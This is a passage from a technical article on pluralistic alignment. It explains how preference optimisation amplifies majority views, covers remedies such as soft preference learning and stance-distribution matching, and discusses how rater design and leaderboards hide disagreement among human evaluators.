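$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,r_k(x,y)$$

One shared reward might favour brevity and another might favour religious language. A few choices by user $i$ could be enough to estimate that user's weights $w_{ik}$ on these rewards. Other systems put the user's past conversations or stated preferences into the prompt.

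In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. She cites gains of 15 to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. This is good evidence that models can adapt to individual habits, but weaker evidence that they can adapt to people with unusual views, whom Lowmanstone and colleagues found hardest to predict.

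An assistant that learns what a user likes to hear may also reinforce what the user already believes. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, fixed values and psychological manipulation among the risks. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which an assistant adapts to legitimate differences but keeps the same safety rules for everyone. Such limits work well for tone and length but are harder to set for political or medical questions, where people may disagree about whether a difference is one of taste or fact.

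Personalisation cannot settle a shared decision either, such as whether a platform should remove the post with the Australian slur. It can also keep useful knowledge from spreading. The Australian annotator's assistant might learn that the word is hateful while her four American colleagues' assistants still treat the post as harmless.

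## How training can enlarge a majority

Suppose 80% of the annotators who compared two replies to the grieving user preferred the secular one and 20% preferred the spiritual one, and the reward model's scores reproduce that split exactly. An assistant trained on those scores could still give the spiritual reply only about once in a million conversations. This loss comes from preference optimisation, the step after reward modelling.

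### From 80% of annotators to 99.9999% of replies

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out how large the effect is. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer reply A to reply B. As the previous section explained, the best-fitting rewards then differ by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. By the formula for the trained model given earlier, the odds of A against B after training are

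$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

After training, the probability of a reply is proportional to its starting probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is that reply's share of the votes. Slocum and colleagues say that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the annotators' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. An 80% preference means odds of 4 to 1. If the model started out equally likely to give either reply, then at $\beta=0.1$ its odds become $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to 1, and it gives the majority's reply 99.9999% of the time. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the result applies to both.

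The calculation assumes only two possible replies, rewards that fit the split exactly and training that reaches its optimum. Slocum and colleagues prove a version for more than two replies, in which $p$ is the share of people who like a reply best. That version needs a single set of rewards that fits all the preferences, and no such set existed for the three replies in the previous section. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten and keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 produces the same model as leaving the rewards alone and setting $\beta$ to 1.

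Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and stopping early usually leaves the minority with a larger share than the formula predicts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that early stopping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is lopsided. DPO is harder to predict. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that its KL constraint holds only at the optimum, so a DPO model can overfit more easily than one trained with an explicit penalty. The 99.9999% figure is therefore best read as the direction in which training pushes, not as a forecast for any particular assistant.

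### One view from recruitment to output

The effect is easier to judge alongside the losses at earlier steps. Suppose that 35% of a population would prefer the spiritual reply. A company recruits 100 annotators through an online platform whose workers are less religious than the public, and 24 of them prefer that reply. A screening test then removes the five annotators who agree least with the company's own labels, all of whom prefer the spiritual reply. That leaves 19 out of 95, or 20%. The numbers are invented, but each step resembles one described in earlier sections.

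For each split among the annotators, the table shows how often the trained assistant would give the spiritual reply if the starting model gave both replies equally often.

| Whose split the reward reflects | Share who prefer the spiritual reply | Output share at β = 1 | Output share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population | 35% | 35% | 0.2% |
| The 100 recruits | 24% | 24% | 0.001% |
| The 95 who passed screening | 20% | 20% | 0.0001% |

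If the company fixed its recruitment and screening but kept $\beta$ at 0.1, the spiritual reply would become about 2,000 times more common. It would still appear in only one conversation in 490, so few users would notice the difference. If the company instead raised $\beta$ to 1 but didn't change its recruitment and screening, the reply would appear 20% of the time, because the data would still lack the views of people who were never asked. To get back to 35%, the company would have to make both changes.

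Recruitment matters much more when it changes which side is the majority. Suppose that 55% of the population prefer the spiritual reply but only 45% of the annotators do. At $\beta=0.1$, an assistant trained on an accurate sample would give the spiritual reply 88% of the time, while one trained on the skewed sample would give it 12% of the time. A ten-point sampling error, which many teams would tolerate in a survey, would change the output by 76 points.

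All of this assumes that the annotators saw a spiritual reply. If all four candidates had been secular, there would have been no split for training to enlarge.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Like Slocum and colleagues, they blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising expected reward and that the penalty counteracts it.

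The algebra supports the second account of why majorities grow. Without a penalty, a model that maximises reward gives only the highest-scoring reply, even if annotators preferred it by just 51% to 49%. With $\beta=0.1$, the same split becomes 60% to 40%. At the usual settings, the penalty limits the majority's growth but doesn't prevent it.

The penalty does cause a different distortion, because it keeps the new model's outputs close to the starting model's. Suppose the starting model gives the spiritual reply only 1% of the time and 35% of annotators hold that view. At $\beta=1$, where the annotators' odds are not enlarged, the trained model gives the spiritual reply about 0.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that the standard method matches people's preferences only when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is evenly balanced, which no real language model is. They also show that replacing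 the KL penalty with others from the same mathematical family does not remove the distortion.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence that starting models are unbalanced is less direct than it looks. For each prompt, they drew two responses from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, both small and old models. The starting model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But the probability of a text is a product over its words, so a longer response is almost always far less likely than a shorter one, as they suggest. A model can express the same view in thousands of wordings, and the total probability of those wordings is what matters for the grieving user. Two particular texts can differ a millionfold in probability even if the model is just as likely to mention faith as to leave it out.

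### Familiar text and careless votes

Annotators may also contribute to the loss of variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises evidence that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would capture this bias too.

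Typicality bias works together with the sharpening described above, so it is more an additional cause than a rival one. Suppose the starting model gives the secular reply 80% of the time and annotators find both replies equally good, but 53.5% choose the secular one because it sounds more familiar. Training then raises the secular share to only 82% at $\beta=1$, but to 94% at $\beta=0.1$. The bias creates a slight majority among annotators who have no substantive preference, and training enlarges it.

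The data matter as well as the formula. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family of open models through successive training stages, testing 13 models on 15 tasks. Two branches went through the same sequence of methods (imitation, DPO, then reinforcement learning) on different data, and they lost different amounts of diversity. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models to imitate people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started out giving less varied answers than the respondents, but with enough examples, all four came close to the human level of variety.

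This second result shows that language models can learn a varied distribution if the training data contain one. It is weaker evidence about whose views they learned. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question coincide, so a model that gave the spiritual reply 65% of the time instead of 35% would get the same score. They also trained the models to imitate answers, which does not enlarge a majority the way maximising a reward does.

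Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that does not change how the model is trained. The user asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. The method resembles the negatively correlated sampling that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used to produce candidate replies.

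The probabilities requested in verbalized sampling may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for many answers at once, on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that the benefit comes from asking for several answers. There is also no reason to expect the probabilities a model writes down to match the share of people who hold each view.

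Sharpening can also help, because it removes noise. Suppose everyone agrees that a reply is dangerous, but a fifth of the votes are careless clicks in its favour. A model that reproduced the votes would give the dangerous reply one time in five, while a model trained at $\beta=0.1$ would almost never give it. Slocum and colleagues raise this point against their own remedy. They report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets, and accept that much of this may be random error, in which case overweighting the majority does some good. Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on why the raters disagreed, which a team can partly find out by asking them the same questions twice.

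Even when the split is real, giving each reply in proportion to its support serves individual users poorly. If 35% of users want the spiritual reply and the assistant gives it to a random 35% of all users, only 54.5% get the reply they wanted. If it always gives the secular reply, 65% do. Proportional answers make more sense when people want to know the range of views. A grieving user would be better off with an assistant that gives its usual reply unless told that the user would like a prayer.

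### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

Such an assistant needs steerability, the ability to adopt a stated perspective when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training towards one view damages this ability. The paper distinguishes default collapse, in which a model given no instructions nearly always expresses one perspective, from steerability loss, in which it also stops expressing others on request. A model could in principle have default collapse and still express other perspectives when asked.

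Dierking and colleagues took their questions from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each is a choice between two reasonable actions at opposite ends of one of Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. They used 1,417 of the questions to train twelve copies of a model, one towards each end of each dimension. They kept the other 1,536 for testing, including every question about work and family.

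The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it chose the matching action both when told to follow one end of the dimension and when told to follow the other. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last column describes a repair tried afterwards.

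| Test on new questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which action fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Argues for the requested side in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The collapse was as strong for work and family as for topics the models were trained on, so they had learned a general leaning and not just a set of answers. But the models lost less than the multiple-choice figures suggest. When they wrote freely, their scores for arguing against the trained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above the neutral score of 4. Near the end of training, some models picked the trained action whatever they were told, but could still write a paragraph in favour of the other action.

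The DPO results suggest that a model's default can collapse to one side while the model remains steerable. All the training pairs favoured the same side, and the default collapsed at every strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty, as the formula predicts for unanimous votes. Steerability fell below 25% with $\beta$ at 0.05 but stayed above 80% with $\beta$ at 2. A developer may therefore be able to give an assistant a firm default and keep it steerable by using a stronger KL penalty, which holds it closer to the starting model.

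The results for RLHF were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In free writing, steerability fell as training went on, and the models with the weakest penalty ended up slightly more steerable than most of the others. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Dierking and colleagues also used RLHF to test what happens when annotators disagree. They reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, as if one person from a divided population had judged each question. With the weakest penalty, the models chose the majority's side by default on 93% of new questions after a 75 to 25 split, about the same as the 92% after unanimous votes. After a 55 to 45 split, they chose it on 70%. Most of the effect of the 75 to 25 split was already present in the reward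 models, which scored the majority's action higher on at least 83% of the questions in every set. The 55 to 45 split had a smaller effect than the formula would give at the optimum, which fits the expectation that real training stops short of it.

### Why steering fails, and a partial repair

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it refuses to, or because it can no longer identify which answer the instruction calls for. To tell these causes apart, Dierking and colleagues described one side of a dimension and asked the model which action matched it, making clear that they were not asking for its preference. In most cases where steering failed, the model also got this question wrong. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

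They then trained the collapsed Llama models further on recognition questions alone, with no instructions to adopt a view. Steerability rose from almost nothing to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Evidently, a model can regain the ability to take the other side after fairly little extra training and still keep a strong default.

The repair left only 87% of the models' written answers usable on average, and only 21% for one of the twelve models. The recognition questions look much like the steering questions, so some of the recovery may come from practice with a similar task, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge.

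A second experiment casts doubt on whether lost recognition explains lost steerability. It used 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans gave opposite majority answers. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If models stopped following instructions because they could no longer recognise the other side's answer, recognition should have fallen too. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability, to 66%, so the repair may work even though the explanation is incomplete.

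Dierking and colleagues do not present these models as typical of commercial assistants, whose developers train them on many goals at once. The finding matters most for a team that trains a model on one side of a disagreement and plans to let users ask for the other. Before relying on this plan, the team should test whether users who ask for the other side get it.

### Soft preference learning

The other remedies change the training objective. The KL penalty does two jobs at once, since it can be split into a reward for variety and a penalty for text that the starting model finds unlikely:

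$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the new model, which is high when it spreads its probability over many responses. $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the new model's responses are ones the starting model would rarely write. Soft preference learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives the first term its own strength, $\alpha$. The optimum for two replies becomes

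$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

When $\alpha=\beta$, this is the standard method. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 stops training from enlarging the annotators' shares. Keeping $\beta$ lower also weakens the starting model's influence, which raising both to 1 would not do. Suppose the starting model gives the spiritual reply 1% of the time and 35% of annotators prefer it. Setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 produces that reply 0.5% of the time, but setting $\alpha$ to 1 and leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 produces it about 25% of the time.

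In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results well below $\alpha=1$. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with $\beta=0.1$ and compared it with a DPO model whose temperature they raised. Soft preference learning offered the better trade-off on all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures. Quality still fell as $\alpha$ grew, but the text never became mostly nonsense, as the DPO model's did at high temperatures. At $\alpha=0.2$, where sample stories were still readable, the formula gives the 35% view a share of about 4% and the 20% view a share of 0.1%, up from 0.2% and 0.0001% but still far below proportional.

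The effect of variety is clearer on mathematics problems. With a single attempt at easy school problems, the DPO model was right 34% of the time, compared with 24% for a soft preference learning model with $\alpha$ just 10% above $\beta$. With 128 attempts at each hard problem, soft preference learning did better, solving 58% against 49% for DPO. Variety helps someone who can check many answers and keep the best, but it makes the first answer less likely to be right.

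None of these experiments compared the models' answers with the views of a real population. In one test, the models responded 32 times to each of 60 political statements. Soft preference learning produced a wider spread of positions than DPO, but a wider spread is not necessarily closer to what people think.

Xiao and colleagues proposed a more radical version that drops the starting model from the objective and aims to match the reward model's preferences exactly. The starting model is normally included because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and without it some of them regain probability. OPT-1.3B trained this way wrote text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks word by word, and lower usually means more natural.

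Their working version matches preferences only among responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. By their measure, it reduced the gap between the trained model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The restriction excludes gibberish, but it could also exclude a legitimate view that rarely appears in the starting model's responses.

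### Stance-distribution matching

Both methods take the annotators' split as the goal, so after a skewed recruitment they would aim for 20% instead of 35%. Dierking and colleagues let the developer set the goal separately. In stance-distribution matching, the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. Let $q(s)$ be the target share for perspective $s$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the new penalty. In the idealised version, the share of each perspective at the optimum is

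$$p(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)$ is the share that ordinary training would have produced. Within a perspective, the model still favours the replies with the highest reward, so a clumsy prayer gains nothing over a kind one. With $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and a target of 35%, the spiritual reply would appear 24% of the time if the annotators matched the population. With the company's 95 annotators, it would appear 14% of the time instead of 0.0001%.

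The practical version needs a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide which prompts raise the disputed question and to rate each answer's stance from 1 to 7. Dierking and colleagues tried it twice on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rewarding one end of one cultural dimension and setting a balanced target for another. In the first run, the model went from choosing the rewarded side 43% of the time to 97%, and its distance from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24, where zero is a perfect match. In the second run, the distance fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the reward worked against the target.

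These are early results. Dierking and colleagues used the same judge to guide the training and to measure its success, and they did not test whether the models remained steerable or how well they wrote in general. The practical version also pools the answers to all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target, so an assistant could meet the target exactly while giving everyone who had lost a parent a spiritual reply and everyone who had lost a friend a secular one.

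To set a target of 35% for the spiritual reply, the developer also needs to know what the population wants, but the company in the example knows only what its 95 annotators chose.

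## How human evaluations hide disagreement

The company could still discover its mistake by testing the finished assistant on people outside its own panel. But a test can also hide disagreement. Suppose 100 grieving people try two assistants and rate each from 0 to 10. Eighty of them want secular replies and twenty want replies that mention faith. Everyone gives assistant A a 7. The eighty give assistant B an 8, and the twenty give it a 3. B's average is

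$$\frac{80\times 8+20\times 3}{100}=7$$

A report that gives only averages would therefore make the two assistants look equally good. A head-to-head vote would be even more misleading, because B would beat A by 80 to 20.

Recording a single verdict for each reply makes B look even better. Suppose the team counts a score of 5 or more as acceptable, shows each of B's replies to three randomly chosen people and records the majority's verdict. Only 80% of people find B's secular replies acceptable, but about 90% of the replies pass, because that is how often at least two of the three people want a secular reply. With five people per reply, the pass rate rises to 94%.

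Publishing the standard deviation would help, since it is 0 for A and 2 for B. But in a longer test, the same standard deviation could mean that a fifth of the people disliked every reply or that everyone disliked a fifth of the replies. Readers can tell these apart only if they know which ratings came from the same person.

### More items or more raters

A team that can afford 2,000 ratings has to decide how many items to test and how many people should rate each one. If 20% of people hold a view, the chance that none of an item's $K$ raters holds it is $0.8^K$. The table compares three designs.

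| Design | Chance that a 20% view is absent from an item's ratings | Standard error of the overall average | Chance that the test misses a topic found in 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 items, 1 rating each | 80% | 0.05 | almost 0% |
| 400 items, 5 ratings each | 33% | 0.07 | 2% |
| 100 items, 20 ratings each | 1% | 0.11 | 37% |

The standard errors assume that a different person gives every rating. They come from

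$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ratings}}}{NK}$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is the variance between items (set to 1 here) and $\sigma^2_{\text{ratings}}$ is the variance among ratings of the same item (set to 4, as for assistant B). With $NK$ fixed at 2,000, only the number of items changes the result, so more items always give a more precise average.

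With one rating per item, the 20% of raters who hold the minority view still supply about 400 of the 2,000 ratings, but nobody can see that they disagree with the others. If 20% of the ratings are "unsafe", everyone might agree that a fifth of the replies are unsafe, or a fifth of the raters might think every reply is unsafe while the rest think none are.

Testing fewer items reduces the range of subjects covered, not the range of opinions on each item. A topic that appears in 1% of prompts would supply about 20 of 2,000 items but only one of 100. If the test leaves out a slur, even twenty raters per item can't reveal disagreement about it. A team can reduce this loss by choosing prompts on subjects likely to divide people. A quick first round of ratings is a less effective way to find divisive items, because two random raters would disagree on only 32% of items that split people 80 to 20.

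### The case for one label per item

For simple comparisons, there is a strong argument for spending the budget on labelling more items rather than on collecting several labels for each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives a team the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers.

If each label is correct with probability $q$, label errors shrink the measured gap between the classifiers to $2q-1$ times its true size. At $q=0.8$ that factor is 0.6. A majority vote of three labels is correct 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.79, or about 1.3 times as high. For the same money, the team could test three times as many items with one label each, which is equivalent to raising the factor by $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times. Testing more items is the better use of the money at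 any $q$, because a majority vote of three can never raise the factor by more than 1.5 times.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found, using existing ratings, that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

Dorner and Hardt explicitly define the "correct" label in their theorem as the one most of the crowd would give. They also assume that any single label is more likely to be right than wrong. Their advice therefore helps a team that wants to know which filter agrees better with the majority, but not one that suspects the majority has missed something, as with the Australian slur.

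### How many raters the simulations recommend

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets to study how many ratings a test needs to tell two models apart. They generated human ratings, answers from a model that followed the same distribution, and slightly distorted answers from a second model. They used the usual 5% significance level, at which a difference counts as significant only if equally good models would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

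Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. A test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item when the metric was the distance between a model's average answer and the human average. With a fixed budget, adding items helped more than adding raters per item if the metric only counted the items on which one model came closer to the human average. Extra raters make each item's average more precise, but a small change in that average rarely changes which model is closer.

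Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categorical ratings, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". On every dataset, at least one metric could separate the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. This is far below the 25,000 ratings in the earlier result, but it applies only to the metric that worked best on each dataset. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the same researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), advise adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

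### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat the ratings of different items as independent, but in practice one person usually rates many items. A strict rater lowers the scores of all of them, and adding items does nothing to cancel that out. If the same $K$ people rate all $N$ items, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

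Suppose differences in raters' strictness account for 1 of the 4 units of variance among ratings of the same item. If twenty people rate all 100 items, the standard error is 0.25, more than twice the 0.11 in the table. If five people rate all 400 items, it is 0.45 instead of 0.07. Having the same people rate both models removes the effect of their general strictness from the comparison, but not the effect of a consistent preference for one model.

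Using the same twenty raters for every item also changes the risk of missing a view. If each item had twenty new raters, a view held by 20% of people would be absent from about one item in a hundred. With the same twenty throughout, there is about a 1% chance that the view is absent from the entire test.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used three datasets. In DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset, every rater judged the same 350 conversations. The second dataset was the comments used to test jury learning, which people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The third, D3code, has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries. They built simulated tests by drawing repeatedly from the real ratings. One version drew new raters for every item, and another,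 used only for DICES and the comments, followed the same raters across items. Each test compared two models, one that copied the human ratings and one that copied them but had 30% of its answers changed at random.

The table shows the smallest budget that separated the models, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

| Data and metric | New raters for each item | Same raters across items |
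|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy against the majority label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES, distance between label shares | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxic comments, accuracy against the majority label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxic comments, distance between label shares | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

The DICES budgets look unchanged partly because the study tried only nine budget sizes. At 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy (the probability of such a result if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When only 20% of the second model's answers were changed, accuracy on DICES required 25,000 ratings if the simulation ignored who the raters were, and even 50,000 were not enough if it took this into account.

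The study's estimates of how many raters are needed are less well supported than its warning about p-values. Each toxic comment had only five real raters, so a simulated panel of 20 reuses their answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results resembled those for the toxic comments, so the apparent success of one rater per comment may partly reflect the small pool. The weaker model also made its mistakes at random, so the study did not test how many raters a team needs to detect failures like Assistant B's, which all fall on the same people.

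### A benchmark built around disagreement

Most safety benchmarks sort prompts into harmful and harmless. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) instead looked for prompts that people disagree about. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, from benign to clearly harmful, and used a search algorithm to choose 150 of the resulting prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One is a question about which objects academic studies most often document in cases of self-harm. A hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

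Keeping all 15,000 ratings changes what counts as a good prediction. Suppose half the raters give a prompt 20 and the other half give it 80. A model that predicts 50 has no error if the benchmark stores only the average, but it is 30 points off for every rater. No single score can do better on average, so a model can improve only by taking into account who is rating.

Li and colleagues tested this by giving models 100 rated prompts and having them predict ratings for the other 50. GPT-4.1 was off by about 20 points when given the person's own ratings and by about 25 when given everyone's averages. GPT-5 did no better. Both models are now old. An average gain of five points could also still leave poor predictions for people with unusual views, as Lowmanstone and colleagues found with other methods.

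PluriHarms has enough raters to show a minority view clearly. A view held by 3% of Americans would have about a 95% chance of appearing in a random panel of 100. But the same 100 people rated every prompt, so any view missing from the panel is missing from the whole benchmark. The benchmark covers one country and one language, and its raters judged prompts rather than a model's replies. Because the researchers selected prompts for disagreement, the benchmark can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. Ghafouri and colleagues also found inconsistent ratings in it, which suggests that some of the spread is noise.

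### What a leaderboard rank conceals

The best-known public evaluations let anyone vote. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site combines the votes into one ranking. Voting is voluntary, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes, so the votes come from people who chose to visit the site and vote. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that they could divide voters in Arena's public data into groups only by the language of the prompt.

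The voters also choose the questions. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. In another 205, voters asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

The mix of prompts can determine which model ranks first. Suppose a model beats a rival in 60% of comparisons on programming and 46% on everything else. If programming makes up 30% of the prompts, the model wins 50.2% overall and ranks above the rival, even though the rival wins most comparisons on other topics. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users set their own weights for each topic, which would expose such a case.

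Rankings also differ between groups of voters. Khalaf and colleagues looked at the five pairs of models that language groups disagreed about most. Two language groups picked at random, weighted by size, prefer different models in these pairs 42 to 47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks below Claude Opus 4, but voters writing in languages other than English favoured it much more than that ranking suggests. Typical pairs would show less disagreement than these five.

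In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, which have since been superseded. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in opinion could move them several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells this kind of recruitment, but they have released the data for others to check.

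The same study shows that knowing which model won overall reveals little about particular qualities. People declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked which model was better overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Most of the conversations they chose to have probably gave them no reason to judge safety.

A rank also can't show whether people find any of the models acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, so a ranking would have shown no change. The same voters became harsher over time, so an "acceptable" label from 2023 reflects a lower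 bar than one from 2024.

The top places in a model ranking can depend on very few people's votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or 30 in a million, can change the order of the leading models.

One remedy is to add voters the main site misses. The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA and has released about 208,000 reactions from it, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). This improves language coverage, but the voters are still volunteers. Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the single winner with a mixture of models, chosen to do as well as possible for the language group it serves worst. On Arena's data, ordinary pooling selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while their method selected four models. A mixture is useful to a company that can send requests to several models.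 Someone choosing one assistant would benefit more from a separate ranking for their language and kind of task.

### What an evaluation report should publish

A report on a recruited panel should explain how the team found its raters, what tests they had to pass, and how many it removed and why. It should also give the number of raters, because 2,000 ratings from five people are much weaker evidence than 2,000 ratings from 400. Sites that use volunteer voters should disclose this and describe the voters' prompts.

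Each rater should have an anonymous code that stays the same across items. With these codes, a reader can see that assistant B's low scores all came from the same twenty people, and can calculate uncertainty correctly. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often leave such codes out. Chen and colleagues needed the codes in Arena's data to show that individual voters had become harsher.

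For each item, the report should give how many people chose each answer. Anyone can then apply a different voting rule, or check whether an LLM judge reproduces the spread of human opinion as well as the majority answer.

Results for subgroups need their own margins of error, based on the number of people in the subgroup rather than the number of ratings. Suppose four of the twenty people who rated all 100 items are religious. They supply 400 ratings, and if the team treats these as independent, the standard error of the group's average is 0.14. If the team allows for differences in strictness between raters, the standard error is 0.52, so the group's true average could easily be a point higher or lower than the published one.

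Some items will remain unresolved after a second look, and the report should list and score them separately. In the HateXplain experiments, models were much less accurate on posts where raters disagreed than on unanimous ones, and a single accuracy figure would hide this difference. For an unresolved item, a team can report the share of raters who agreed with the model instead of marking the model's answer right or wrong.

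Privacy limits how much of this a team can release. Arena's voter codes are hashed, but they derive from network addresses, so random codes would be safer. Background information is riskier. Li and colleagues collected 10 demographic traits and 21 psychological measures from each of 100 raters. Ten yes-or-no traits alone allow 1,024 combinations, so most people in a panel of 100 could have a unique combination. The researchers released their data without names and warn that others could misuse the findings to profile or stereotype people.

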